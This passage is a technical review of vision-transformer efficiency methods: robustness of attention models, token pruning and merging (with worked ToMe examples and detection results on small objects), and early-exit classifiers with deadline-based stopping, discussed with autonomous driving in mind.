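| ConvFormer-S18 | None | 83.0% | 51.7 | 25.3% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| CAFormer-S18 | None | 83.6% | 47.4 | 33.5% | 48.7% | 36.6% |
| ConvFormer-S18 | ImageNet-21K | 83.7% | 47.5 | 33.4% | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CAFormer-S18 | ImageNet-21K | 84.1% | 44.8 | 43.3% | 54.1% | 41.2% |

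On corrupted images and on ImageNet-A, attention helped about as much as training on ten times as many images. On renditions and sketches, attention helped little, while the extra images added about 5 points. For the largest versions, with around 100 million weights, more data helped far more than attention did. Pre-training raised ConvFormer's ImageNet-A score by 23 points, while attention raised it by 8.

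Part of attention's benefit is higher ordinary accuracy. Comparing CAFormer-S36 with the larger ConvFormer-M36 removes that part, since both reach 84.5% on ImageNet. CAFormer still does better by 1.8 points of mCE and 3.3 points on ImageNet-A, but by less than one point on renditions and sketches. It also needs 8.0 billion multiply-adds instead of 12.8 billion. Yu and colleagues used a different optimiser for CAFormer, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that attention adds some robustness beyond what higher accuracy brings, mostly to corruption and to the odd photographs in ImageNet-A. This benefit may not come from which parts of the image the network attends to, since making attention more varied had no clear effect on robustness in Ponnock's experiments.

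DualFormer shows what can happen when a designer keeps only part of the attention. In its last two stages, half of each token's numbers go through attention and the other half through convolution. Yokoi and Hotta report that DualFormer-S18 matches their own CAFormer-S18 on ImageNet with 22% fewer multiply-adds, but scores 31.5% on ImageNet-A against 36.3%. ConvFormer-S18, with no attention, scored 28.4% in the same tests. (Yu and colleagues had reported 25.3% for that network, so small gaps between different papers' ImageNet-A scores mean little.)

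In driving, both the architecture and the training data make a large difference. Mallak and Maalouf (*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, 2026) trained networks to steer a simulated car on a rural road on dry summer days, then tested them with changes to the scene, season, weather, time of day or other road users. On average, the CNN succeeded in 40.4% of the changed conditions and the ViT in 57.2%. Even with about a third of the training drives, the ViT succeeded in 52.4%. But it took 16.8 milliseconds per decision, about 2.4 times as long as the CNN, so a larger CNN that used the same time might have narrowed the gap.

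Using features from large pre-trained models raised the success rate more than switching from a CNN to a ViT. With features from DINO, an earlier model in the DINOv3 line, the ViT's success rate rose to 84.0%. With features from BLIP-2, a model that links pictures and text, it reached 88.5%, but each decision took more than two seconds. The DINO version took about 40 milliseconds, which is all the time available per frame at 25 frames a second.

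## What is lost when a model drops or merges parts of the image?

Many patches of a photograph contribute little to a ViT's output. Sky may fill sixty of the 196 patches, and the network does as much computation on each of them as on a patch showing a face. Token reduction saves some of that computation by dropping tokens partway through the network (pruning) or averaging similar ones (merging). On ordinary photographs, a good method can cut DeiT-Small's computation by a quarter and lose less than half a percentage point of accuracy. The loss is larger on corrupted images and small objects, and it depends a lot on which layers drop or merge tokens.

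### Choosing which tokens to drop

EViT ranks patches by the attention the class token gives them, which the network already computes. It keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked patches and merges the rest into one extra token, which retains some of their information. EViT works on a trained network without retraining. In the first layers, though, the class token holds little information about the image, so its attention may be a poor guide to which patches matter.

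DynamicViT learns the ranking instead. It adds small scoring modules to some layers, trains them together with the network, and keeps a fixed share of the tokens (Nguyen and Cheung, 2025, *Token Compression Meets Compact Vision Transformers*).

Other methods vary the number of tokens from image to image. ATS, which needs no training, samples tokens by significance and keeps fewer when attention concentrates on a few places. *Later Is Better* (Cha, Yoon and Lee, 2026) lists A-ViT among the methods that learn during training how many tokens each image needs.

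When the number of tokens varies, so does the running time, and unfamiliar images can shift it in either direction. *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers* (2026) compares two methods that use large patches in some parts of an image and small ones in others. The first decides with a fixed threshold, and its share of tokens ranged across the test sets from 50% (on ImageNet-Sketch) to 89%. The second uses a learned policy with a target of 85%, and its share stayed between 74% and 90%. A high share can make the model miss its deadline, while a low one means it processes unfamiliar images in less detail than familiar ones.

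### Merging six tokens by hand

Token Merging (ToMe) averages similar tokens and needs no retraining. It removes a fixed number of tokens, r, in each layer, between self-attention and the feed-forward network. In a simplified example with six patches, tokens of two numbers each, and r = 2, ToMe assigns the tokens alternately to two sets, A and B.

| Token | Shows | Vector | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
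| 1 | Sky | (1, 0) | A |
| 2 | Sky | (0.96, 0.28) | B |
| 3 | Sky | (0.96, −0.28) | A |
| 4 | Road | (0, 1) | B |
| 5 | Road | (0.28, 0.96) | A |
| 6 | Pedestrian | (−0.8, 0.6) | B |

ToMe links each token in A to the most similar token in B. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the tokens' keys, but here we can use the vectors themselves. Token 1 links to token 2 (0.96), token 3 also links to token 2 (0.84), and token 5 links to token 4 (0.96). ToMe merges the two most similar pairs and leaves token 3 unmerged. Four tokens remain: a merged sky token at (0.98, 0.14), a merged road token at (0.14, 0.98), the third sky token and the pedestrian.

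ToMe also records how many patches each token contains, now 2, 2, 1 and 1, and uses these counts as weights in later averages. In self-attention, it adds ln s to the score of a token with count s. This multiplies the token's weight by s before normalisation, so the token gets as much weight as s identical tokens would get combined.

Suppose the next layer leaves the vectors as they are. Set A now holds the third sky token and the road pair, and set B holds the sky pair and the pedestrian. The third sky token matches the sky pair well, at 0.91. The road pair's best match is the pedestrian, at only 0.48, but r is still 2, so ToMe merges them too:

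(2 × (0.14, 0.98) + (−0.8, 0.6)) / 3 = (−0.17, 0.85).

The pedestrian is now one third of a token that consists mostly of road.

The merged vector also has a length of 0.87, although all six original vectors had length 1. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Token Fusion* that averaging shrinks tokens like this, which gives later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Their method, ToFu, restores the length.

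*Token Merging* (2022) claims that its method, ToMe, can merge many tokens in both foreground and background "without losing information". In one of its pictures, a monkey holds an orange that covers a single patch, and the orange keeps its own token to the end. Merging identical tokens loses only their positions. But when r, the number of tokens merged per layer, is fixed, ToMe has to keep merging after it runs out of near-duplicates, and a small object like the orange may then lose its token.

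### Small and distant objects

A car close to the camera may cover 60 patches, and it remains easy to recognise if the network drops half of them. A pedestrian far down the road may cover only one patch, so dropping it removes the pedestrian entirely. ImageNet photographs seldom test this because most of them show one fairly large object.

Detection is a harder test because the network has to find and locate every object. The usual score, average precision (AP), is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Islam (2026) used VisDrone, a set of drone pictures, in *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection*. One frame contains 317 objects, 280 of them smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The detector uses a ViT-Large, and all rows of the table use the same weights, without retraining.

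| Setting | Operations (billions) | Time on an H100 | AP | AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 2,048 pixels wide | 12,956 | 179.8 ms | 48.38 | 39.63 |
| ToMe, 71% of tokens | 9,948 | 175.7 ms | 42.25 | 31.30 |
| Image shrunk to 1,792 pixels | 9,838 | 145.8 ms | 47.33 | 38.13 |
| VGTok, 70% of tokens | 9,822 | 152.5 ms | 47.94 | 39.26 |

ToMe lowered the overall score by 13% and the score on small objects by 21%, and it saved almost no time. Shrinking the image before it enters the network takes about as much computation as ToMe, runs faster, and lowers the small-object score by only 1.5 points. Any token-reduction method for a detector should outperform this simpler method.

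Islam's own method, VGTok, narrowly outperforms shrinking the whole image. Before the network runs, VGTok covers the frame with patches of 16, 32 or 64 pixels, using the small ones where something stands out from its surroundings. Road markings also stand out, so a second test keeps the large patches wherever brightness changes in only one direction, as it does along a painted line. This test sometimes mistakes real objects for markings. At 70% of the tokens, the detector misses 13% of the objects centred in a patch that the test kept large, against 0.5% of those centred in the smallest patches. VGTok also loses its advantage when far fewer tokens are kept. With 40% of the tokens and no retraining, it scores 40.56, while an image shrunk to 1,536 pixels scores 45.52 with similar computation. When the full detector runs on the same fast attention program, VGTok is no faster at equal accuracy.

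A detector can miss more objects after pruning even when the remaining patches cover almost all of the objects' area, so measuring coverage is not enough to check a pruning method. Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, tested this on driving recordings from event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. They kept the 60% of image regions with the most events and blanked the rest. Three detectors kept about 95% of their AP. But in one of them, SATE, recall for small objects fell from 11.9% to 6.6%, even though the kept regions covered 99% of the small objects' area and 93% of their immediate surroundings.

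Feng and Zhou don't know why this happened. Ranking the regions by contrast with their neighbours covered less of the small objects (93%) but raised recall for them to 12.4%, slightly above the figure for the full input. It also removed the middles of large objects, and overall AP fell from 28.2 to 23.8. SATE is not a plain ViT, and the test blanked regions instead of removing tokens, so the numbers may not apply to plain ViTs that drop tokens. The test still shows that average accuracy can hold up while a detector misses nearly half of the small objects it used to find.

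Detectors also need the background, because their final stage works from the patch tokens. *Revisiting Token Pruning for Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (Liu, Gehrig and colleagues, 2023) recommends setting pruned tokens aside instead of deleting them, so that later layers can use them again. With this and other changes, the accuracy loss on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, fell from about 1.5 points to 0.3. *Revisiting Token Compression for Accelerating ViT-based Sparse Multi-View 3D Object Detectors* (2026) warns that in networks that combine several car cameras to locate objects in three dimensions, pruning can discard background that is useful as an example of what is not an object.

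### Lost content or mismatched weights?

Token reduction can also fail on easy images. Nguyen and Cheung tested three methods, ToMe, ToFu and PiToMe, on AutoFormer-S, a compact ViT whose dimensions come from an automated search. AutoFormer-S classifies 81.66% of ImageNet correctly. PiToMe is a variant of ToMe that tries to merge large uniform areas first. The numbers of removed tokens below are probably per layer, judging by the computation saved.

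| Tokens removed | Computation saved | ToMe | PiToMe | ToFu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 81.66% | 81.66% | 81.66% |
| 3 | 11% | 30.60% | 29.88% | 30.72% |
| 9 | 34% | 29.45% | 30.10% | 30.69% |
| 18 | 62% | 22.03% | 29.48% | 31.99% |
| 9, after retraining | 34% | 79.22% | 78.74% | 78.17% |

Nguyen and Cheung consider whether the removed tokens held information the network needed or the remaining tokens no longer suited the weights. Their results favour the second explanation. If missing information were the main cause, accuracy should fall steadily as more tokens are removed. Instead, it falls 51 points at the mildest setting, and tripling the removals lowers ToMe's accuracy by about one more point. ToFu does slightly better with 18 removals than with 3. DeiT-Small, a network of similar size, keeps 79.4% accuracy when ToMe removes eight tokens per layer, so most of those tokens can't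 be essential for classifying ImageNet photographs.

Retraining restored nearly 50 points at the same saving, which supports the same conclusion because retraining cannot bring back lost information. This evidence is weaker, though, because a retrained network can learn to move information out of a token before the token disappears. The 2.4 points that ToMe still lacks after retraining may be a real loss of content, or the training may not have suited this network.

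Position is a likelier cause of the mismatch than vector length, which is probably not the cause because ToFu corrects it and failed just as badly. AutoFormer's attention depends on the relative positions of patches, so a program that removes tokens must also update the table of those positions. *TinyDrop*, a pruning method, does this by selecting the matching rows and columns (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). If the merging program left the table unchanged, even a few removals would give most pairs of tokens the wrong relative position. Accuracy would then collapse at once and stay about level, as it did here. This is a guess, but one could test it by copying each merged token back to all its original places before the next layer. The network would lose the same detail but keep its usual number and arrangement of tokens.

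Nobody would put a model with 29% accuracy into a car, so a failure this large is not dangerous in itself, but a milder mismatch might lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by one point and go unnoticed. Even the repaired model is a doubtful choice for the computation it needs. It reaches 79.22% with 3.3 billion multiply-adds, while CARE-S2, which combines convolution with linear attention, reaches 82.1% with 1.9 billion.

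### Removing tokens late

Most methods that need no retraining remove the same number of tokens in every layer. Cha and colleagues found that this choice, which usually gets little attention, explains much of the damage on corrupted images. They remove few tokens in the early layers and many in the late ones. With L layers and R removals in total, layer ℓ removes

r(ℓ) = R (ℓ/L)^γ / Σₖ (k/L)^γ.

Setting γ = 0 gives the usual flat schedule. With 12 layers and γ = 2, the layers' shares of the removals are proportional to 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 144, which add up to 650. The first layer makes 1/650 of the removals (0.15%) and the last makes 144/650 (22%). The second row below shows the rounded numbers for R = 192.

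| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Late, γ = 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |

The last layer can remove just 23 tokens, not 42, because only 47 of the original 197 are left by then and the program removes at most half of the tokens in any layer. That leaves 24 tokens, compared with 101 under the flat schedule.

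The late schedule removes far more tokens but saves about the same work, because a token removed late has already been through most of the network. With ToMe, a token removed in layer ℓ skips that layer's feed-forward network, which is about 0.61 of a layer's work, and the 12 − ℓ layers that follow. Without removal, 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, for a total of 2,364 token-layers. The flat schedule saves 587 of them, or 25%, and the late one saves 612, or 26%. Cha and colleagues always match the two so that the late schedule needs no more computation than the flat one. On a graphics card processing 64 images at a time, both took 54.6 milliseconds per batch, compared with 67.1 for the full DeiT-Small. They didn't time single images on a small board, where the saving could be quite different.

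On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the worst level, the full DeiT-Small has an average accuracy of 39.40% over the 15 corruptions. ToMe lowers this to 37.99% with the flat schedule and 39.16% with the late schedule. The late schedule therefore recovers 1.17 of the 1.41 points lost, or 83%. At a saving of only 7%, the loss is much smaller, and the late schedule recovers 99% of it. The benefit of the late schedule grows steadily as the images get worse, from 0.28 points on clean photographs to 1.17 at severity 5.

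The late schedule helped all five methods tested, some more than others. The last column shows the share of each method's loss on DeiT-Small that the schedule recovered.

| Method | How it reduces tokens | Flat | Late | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMe | Merges similar pairs | 37.99% | 39.16% | 83% |
| EViT | Drops the least attended | 35.98% | 38.50% | 74% |
| ATC | Merges whole clusters | 37.55% | 38.65% | 59% |
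| ATS | Samples a subset | 33.92% | 34.88% | 18% |
| PiToMe | Merges uniform areas first | 37.67% | 37.90% | 13% |

The 83% in the paper's headline is therefore the result for ToMe. The choice of method also matters, because ATS loses 4.5 points even with the late schedule, more than ToMe loses with the flat one.

With ToMe, the late schedule beat the flat one on all nine networks tested, by 1.12 to 1.80 points. The networks ranged from DeiT-Small to ViT-Large and were trained in four ways, including from captions and by filling in missing parts of images. On ImageNet-A, five networks gained between 1.24 and 2.60 points, and three of them scored higher than they did with all their tokens. The gains on renditions and sketches were mostly below half a point. On two sets of sketches and clip art, DeiT-Small gained nothing.

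A schedule with most removals in the early layers scored 0.87 points below the flat schedule, even though it removed only 60 tokens and used slightly more computation. DiffRate, a separate method that learns its schedule from labelled ImageNet pictures, supports the same conclusion. It put 57% of DeiT-Small's removals in the last three layers, and the formula puts 56% there. In DiffRate's own program, the learned schedule scored 36.82% on the corrupted images, the formula 36.30% and the flat schedule 34.33%.

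### Why early removals do more harm

Cha and colleagues removed 16 tokens in a single layer and measured how much the network's final scores changed, to see where the harm arises. Removals in the first four layers changed the scores at least six times as much as removals in the last four, for every method and kind of corruption tried. With ToMe and noisy images, they changed the scores 31 times as much.

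Their explanation is that an error made early passes through more layers. To a first approximation, each later layer k multiplies a small error δ by a matrix Jₖ, so an error made in layer ℓ arrives at the end as

J₁₂ J₁₁ … Jₗ₊₁ δ.

If corruption makes every layer amplify errors 5% more than usual, an error from layer 1 passes through 11 more layers and ends up 1.05¹¹ = 1.71 times as large as it would on a clean image. An error from layer 10 passes through only two more and ends up 1.10 times as large. This would explain why removing tokens late helps most on the most corrupted images.

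The measurements fit this in direction. The researchers shifted every patch token at random by 10% of its length and recorded the relative change in the final class token. When they did this after one of the first four layers, the class token changed by about 6% on clean images and 9% on noisy ones. After one of the last four layers, it changed by 2 to 2.5% on both. Even the early errors shrank by the final layer, so the paper's word, "amplification", is a little misleading. But early errors still affect the final class token more than late ones do, and noise widens the difference.

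Some of the damage comes from noise leading ToMe to merge the wrong tokens, but more comes from when it removes tokens. To test the effect of wrong merges, Cha and colleagues made ToMe apply to each corrupted image the merges it had chosen for the clean version. This raised the flat schedule's score by 0.80 points, while removing tokens late raised it by 1.17.

The class token gives late removal a small unfair advantage. By the time ToMe merges tokens in the last layer, the class token has finished gathering information from the patches, so the merge can't affect the answer. Leaving the last two layers out of both schedules only reduced the gain from 1.17 to 1.09 points. Networks that average all patch tokens at the end gained just as much, even though a last-layer merge can affect their answer. Cha and colleagues didn't test detectors. A detector that has to locate a cyclist from 24 remaining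 tokens may need a different schedule.

### One answer in ten still changes

With the late schedule, DeiT-Small is only 0.24 percentage points less accurate than the full model on the corrupted images, but its answer differs from the full model's on 10.8% of them. With the flat schedule, the answers differ on 19.1%. Cha and colleagues counted these changes over 750,000 cases.

| Change from the full model's answer | Flat | Late |
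|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Wrong to right | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| One wrong answer to another | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| All changes | 19.1% | 10.8% |

Most of the changes replace one wrong answer with another, as expected when the full model is wrong on 61% of these images. These changes can still matter in driving, because some wrong answers are more dangerous than others. The gains and losses of right answers nearly cancel, so accuracy differs by only 0.24 points. That figure alone doesn't show the about 11,500 cases that the full model got right and the reduced one got wrong. We don't know how many of the changes are specific to token reduction, because the paper doesn't report how often two separately trained copies of DeiT-Small disagree.

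### Keeping every patch but working on few

LookupViT, from Google DeepMind, avoids the choice between keeping and discarding. Koner, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *LookupViT*, trained a network from the start with two sets of tokens. The N = 196 ordinary tokens, called lookup tokens, stay to the end but get little processing. A much smaller set of M compressed tokens, which start as a shrunken copy of the same grid, gets the full treatment. Each layer works in three steps:

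1. The compressed tokens gather information from the lookup tokens by attention.
2. The compressed tokens go through ordinary self-attention and a full-size feed-forward network.
3. The lookup tokens receive information back, using the attention weights from the first step in reverse, and then pass through a very narrow feed-forward network.

One layer requires (3NM + 2M²)d + (4N + 15M)d² multiply-adds, compared with 2N²d + 12Nd² in a plain ViT. For ViT-Base (d = 768) with a 5 × 5 grid of compressed tokens, that is 0.70 billion instead of 1.45 billion.

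When the researchers removed LookupViT's lookup tokens and kept only 25 coarse tokens, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.1% to 69.2%. The table compares versions of LookupViT with a plain ViT-Base that the researchers trained in the same way.

| Network | Operations (billions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 35.1 | 78.6% | 56.4% | 25.8% | 6.7% |
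| LookupViT, 5 × 5 | 16.5 | 79.1% | 56.4% | 25.9% | 5.4% |
| LookupViT, 7 × 7 | 21.9 | 79.7% | 58.4% | 28.0% | 7.6% |
| LookupViT, 10 × 10 | 33.6 | 80.2% | 59.9% | 29.1% | 8.1% |

The smallest LookupViT in the table only ties with ViT on corrupted images and renditions and does worse on ImageNet-A, although Koner and colleagues write that LookupViT does better "across the board". The 7 × 7 version needs 38% less computation than the plain ViT and does better on every test. By contrast, adding ToMe or EViT to an already trained DeiT-Small lowered its accuracy on corrupted images under either schedule. The 10 × 10 version needs about as much computation as the plain ViT and scores 3.5 points higher on ImageNet-C.

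Some of this gain reflects higher accuracy on ordinary photographs, an advantage that shrinks with more training data. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, the plain ViT-Base reaches 83.7% on ImageNet, the 7 × 7 version 83.0% and the 10 × 10 version 83.9%. LookupViT's lead in robustness looks bigger at the ViT-Large size, but the plain ViT-Large had trained unstably and was less accurate than the plain ViT-Base. Koner and colleagues did not test object detection, so it is unknown whether keeping all the lookup tokens prevents the model from missing small objects.

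### Letting a smaller model choose

TinyDrop leaves the selection to a second, much smaller network. The small network classifies the picture first. If its confidence c exceeds a threshold τ, its answer stands and the large ViT never runs. Otherwise, a heat map of the patches that most influenced the small network's answer ranks the patches, and the large ViT receives only the top ones. The share to drop is

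r = 0.7 (c/τ)^½.

With a threshold of 0.8 and a small-network confidence of 0.4, TinyDrop removes 49% of the patches before the large network's first layer. It removes more when the small network's confidence is higher.

Wang and colleagues report that TinyDrop cuts a ViT-Large from 61.6 billion operations per image to 9.6 billion on average, while accuracy falls from 85.8% to 85.2%. Very little of that saving comes from dropping tokens. The confidence test alone cut the average to 11.6 billion at the same accuracy, while dropping tokens alone cut it only to 29.4 billion and lowered accuracy to 84.5%.

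The TinyDrop tests used only ordinary ImageNet photographs. On a road, the large network might not get the chance to correct the small one's mistakes. If the small network misses a distant pedestrian, its heat map gives that patch a low rank, and the large network, which might have recognised the pedestrian, never receives the patch. If the small network is confident enough that the road is empty, the large one doesn't run at all.

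## When may a model answer early, and what if it is confidently wrong?

TinyDrop uses a small network to decide whether a large one has to run. Early exit builds a similar choice into a single network. Engineers attach extra classifiers to some of its intermediate layers, and when one of them produces an answer with high enough confidence, the network returns that answer and skips the remaining layers. On ordinary photographs, this typically cuts average computation by 40 to 50% and lowers accuracy by one or two points. However, the hardest images take as long as before, and an early classifier can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

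### Exits and exit rules

The simplest exit applies a matrix and a softmax to the class token, as a ViT's final stage does. In DeiT-Small, with 1,000 classes, this takes 384,000 multiply-adds, about a thousandth of what a layer takes. The network stops at the first exit whose highest class probability reaches a threshold λ. If none does, the network uses the output of its last layer as usual. An engineer can change λ without retraining the network, and lowering it makes the network faster but, on average, less accurate.

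Some systems use entropy instead of confidence, H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, which is low when a few classes have most of the probability. The two rules can lead to different decisions. An exit that gives 90% to "truck" and 10% to "bus" has an entropy of 0.33. If the exit spreads the remaining 10% evenly over 99 other classes, its confidence is still 90% but its entropy is 0.78. A rule that stops when entropy is below 0.5 would accept the first answer but not the second. Other systems wait until several exits in a row give the same answer.

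Researchers often train all the exits jointly, by minimising a weighted sum of their losses:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ CE(true label, exit i).

The exits share layers but work best when those layers produce different features. The first exit improves if layer 2 already separates the classes, while the last exit may do better if layer 2 keeps detail that later layers can use.

### Why the early layers of a ViT make poor exits

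Xu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LGViT*, attached plain classifiers to intermediate layers of a trained ViT-Base and tested them on CIFAR-100. The classifier after layer 5 was 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the original one after layer 12, and the classifier after layer 10 was still 4.0 points less accurate. They concluded that the shallow layers haven't built up enough features, and that the deeper intermediate layers don't single out the object as well as the last layer does. The second conclusion rests partly on attention heat maps, which are weak evidence of what a network can recognise, but the accuracy figures don't depend on them.

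LGViT replaces the plain classifiers with two kinds of small network. In the lower half of the ViT, each exit runs a convolution over the grid of patch tokens to pick up local detail. In the upper half, each exit averages each block of neighbouring tokens into one and applies self-attention to the results. Both kinds add the class token to their output before classifying it. By the paper's formulas, a convolutional exit with 3 × 3 filters takes about 16% of the arithmetic of a ViT-Base layer, and an attention exit with 2 × 2 blocks takes about 8%. When an image passes several exits without stopping, the model does the arithmetic for all of them.

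Xu and colleagues train LGViT in two stages to avoid the conflict between exits. They first train the ViT and its final classifier, then freeze both and train only the exits, which learn from the final layer as well as from the labels. On ImageNet, LGViT reached 80.3% accuracy, against 81.8% for the full ViT-Base. The reported speed-up of 1.70 counts layers and leaves out the exits' own computation. Multiply-adds fell from 16.93 billion to an average of 10.65 billion, a factor of 1.59.

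The special exits mainly improve speed. With the same two-stage training on CIFAR-100, plain classifiers were almost as accurate overall (88.2% against 88.5%), but images exited later, and the speed-up was 1.57× instead of 1.87×.

Dong, He and colleagues (*EnViT*, AAAI 2026) kept joint training but tried to reduce the conflict within it. Their ViT-Base has six exits, one after every second layer. During training, each image skips some layers at random. The chance of skipping a layer is zero up to the first exit and rises in steps to 30% at the end. Images in the same batch therefore take different routes, and the corrections from different exits overlap less. The final classifier also teaches the earlier exits by ordinary distillation with a temperature of 4.

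The table shows each exit's accuracy on CIFAR-100 when it has to classify every test image, not just the easy ones.

| Training | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 60.48% | 75.61% | 83.13% | 87.21% | 88.85% | 89.40% |
| Joint, with distillation | 61.37% | 78.05% | 83.46% | 86.51% | 87.68% | 87.73% |
| EnViT (distillation and skipping) | 61.94% | 79.02% | 84.67% | 87.72% | 88.85% | 89.94% |

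Distillation alone helped the first three exits and hurt the last three. When random skipping was added, every exit did at least as well as under plain joint training. But the same ViT without exits scores 91.66%, so an image that goes through all 12 layers gets a slightly less reliable answer than it would from the original network.

The paper's main claim is an accuracy gain of 0.36 to 7.92% over other early-exit methods, with a speed-up of 1.72 to 2.23 times. The lower figure is the lead over the best competing method on CIFAR-100, and the higher one is the lead over the worst on a set of car photographs. On a set of food photographs, EnViT only tied with the best competing method. It was 0.7 to 2.4 points less accurate than the full ViT-Base across the five datasets. On ImageNet, it reached 80.45% at a speed-up of 1.72, compared with 81.63% for the full model. Dong and colleagues measured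 78.61% for LGViT on ImageNet in their own run of the method, 1.7 points below what Xu and colleagues had reported, so the real gap between the two methods may be small.

An engineer would also want to compare these networks with a smaller one that has no exits. EnViT's ImageNet result takes about 10 billion multiply-adds per image on average. DeiT-Small, distilled from a CNN, reaches 81.2% with 4.6 billion and takes the same time for every image. A network with exits can do better than a smaller one without them if its design suits early exit. *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues, 2024) reports such a result for MSDNet, a CNN designed for early exit. The large version with exits scored 72.1% on ImageNet, while a small version without them scored 70.7% with at least as much computation.

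These are all results on ordinary test images. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested corrupted or otherwise shifted ones.

### Average time and worst-case time

Suppose a ViT has 12 layers that take 3 milliseconds each, with exits after layers 4, 8 and 12. Each of the two early exits takes 1 millisecond to evaluate. The shares and accuracies in this example are invented.

| Exit | Share of images leaving | Accuracy on those images | Full network on the same images | Time |
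|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 50% | 96% | 97% | 13 ms |
| Layer 8 | 30% | 90% | 92% | 26 ms |
| Layer 12 | 20% | 60% | 60% | 38 ms |

The averages are

time = 0.5 × 13 + 0.3 × 26 + 0.2 × 38 = 21.9 ms,

accuracy = 0.5 × 96% + 0.3 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 87.0%.

The full network takes 36 milliseconds for every image and gets 88.1% right. The exits therefore save 39% of the time on average and lower accuracy by 1.1 points. But the hardest fifth of the images now take 38 milliseconds instead of 36, because the network evaluates two exits without stopping at either.

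With a deadline of 40 milliseconds, the full network and the early-exit version both finish every frame on time, so the exits only save energy. With a deadline of 30 milliseconds, the full network misses every frame and the early-exit version misses one in five. Those misses fall on the hard images, and they probably come in runs because neighbouring video frames look alike. Fog could make more frames late. If only 20% of the images left at layer 4, 30% at layer 8 and 50% at the end, the average time would rise to 29.4 milliseconds and half of the frames would miss the 30-millisecond deadline.

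An engineer who needs an answer for every frame must either buy a chip fast enough for the network's slowest path or make the network stop when time runs out.

### Stopping by the clock

Guan, Ouyang and Zhang (2026), in *UniExit*, published in November, describe a system that stops by the clock. Before each exit, a very small network predicts how long the chip will need to reach and evaluate the next one, given the current clock speeds and the load from other programs. The main network continues only if

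time used + predicted time to the next exit + safety margin ≤ deadline.

Otherwise it evaluates the current exit and returns its answer. In the example above, with a 30-millisecond deadline, the network would have used 24 milliseconds by the end of layer 8. Finishing would take another 12 milliseconds and miss the deadline, so it would answer from layer 8.

Guan and colleagues tested this on a Jetson Xavier NX and an Orin Nano with two CNNs and a small language model, but no ViT. Earlier systems use a table of running times measured in advance to decide when to stop. They met most deadlines at fixed clock speeds, but missed many more when the researchers lowered the speeds one step every 10 milliseconds and then raised them again, as a chip might do to save power or stay cool. Under these changing speeds, UniExit met 97.7 to 98.6% of its deadlines for image classification by widening its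 safety margin whenever the speeds became unstable. With a fixed margin, it met only 93 to 94%.

Even 98.6% is not a guarantee. At 25 frames a second, it means a late answer about every three seconds.

The experiments also show how much computation unused exits can add. With ResNet-50, processing an image through the whole network and evaluating every exit on the way took 134% of the original arithmetic. With MobileNetV2, a smaller CNN, the figure was 146%. UniExit decides whether to continue before it evaluates an exit, so it normally evaluates only one, and the figures fall to 101% and 112%.

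UniExit meets its deadlines by not using confidence to decide when to answer. If another program slows the chip just as a cyclist comes out of a side street, the network may have to answer from a shallow layer, even if confidence there is low. The braking system then needs a measure of the answer's confidence, or at least a record of which layer produced it.

### An early layer that is confident and wrong

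In December 2024, Mofakhami and colleagues demonstrated the main danger of confidence rules on a ViT with a classifier after every layer. They used an ImageNet photograph of a snake, an easy picture with a simple background and no distracting objects. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the classifier at layer 5 was overconfident, so the network stopped there and gave the wrong answer.

One picture shows that a model can be confidently wrong at an early layer, but not how often this happens. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) tested a 24-layer language model on a task with two possible answers. At the fourth layer, the model had more than 70% confidence in the wrong answer for about 12% of the examples. An image classifier with 1,000 classes may behave differently.

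Mofakhami and colleagues propose replacing confidence with measured accuracy. For each exit, they sort held-out images into 50 bins by confidence and measure the exit's accuracy in each bin. If layer 5 was right on only half of the images to which it gave 76 to 78% confidence, its prediction for a new image with 77% confidence counts as 50% reliable, and the network continues to the next layer. This corrects for a layer that is generally overconfident, but it can't distinguish the snake from images that the layer classifies correctly with the same confidence.

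A network can become more confident in a wrong answer as the image passes through more layers. Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found this in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, where they trained ResNets of up to 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, with an exit at every block or every sixth block. The networks classified nearly all the training images correctly but were about 7 points less accurate on new ones. In the deepest network, loss fell almost to zero with depth on the test images it finally got right, but rose on those it got wrong as it became more confident in the wrong class.

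If ViTs behave the same way, a stricter threshold offers less protection than it seems to. Raising it from 75% to 95% would stop the snake image from exiting at layer 5, and the later layers might then recognise it. But if the whole network misclassifies an image, its confidence in the wrong answer could still reach 95% a few layers later. Püttschneider and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, there is a threshold at which every early answer is correct, but only for the images the network was trained on.

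When the researchers loosened the threshold, accuracy fell faster with exits at every block than at every sixth block, because each additional exit gives the model another chance to answer too soon.

### Would better calibration help?

A model usually answers early when its confidence reaches a threshold. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibrating this confidence, so that it matches how often the model is right, isn't enough. The decision to continue also depends on whether a later answer would be better.

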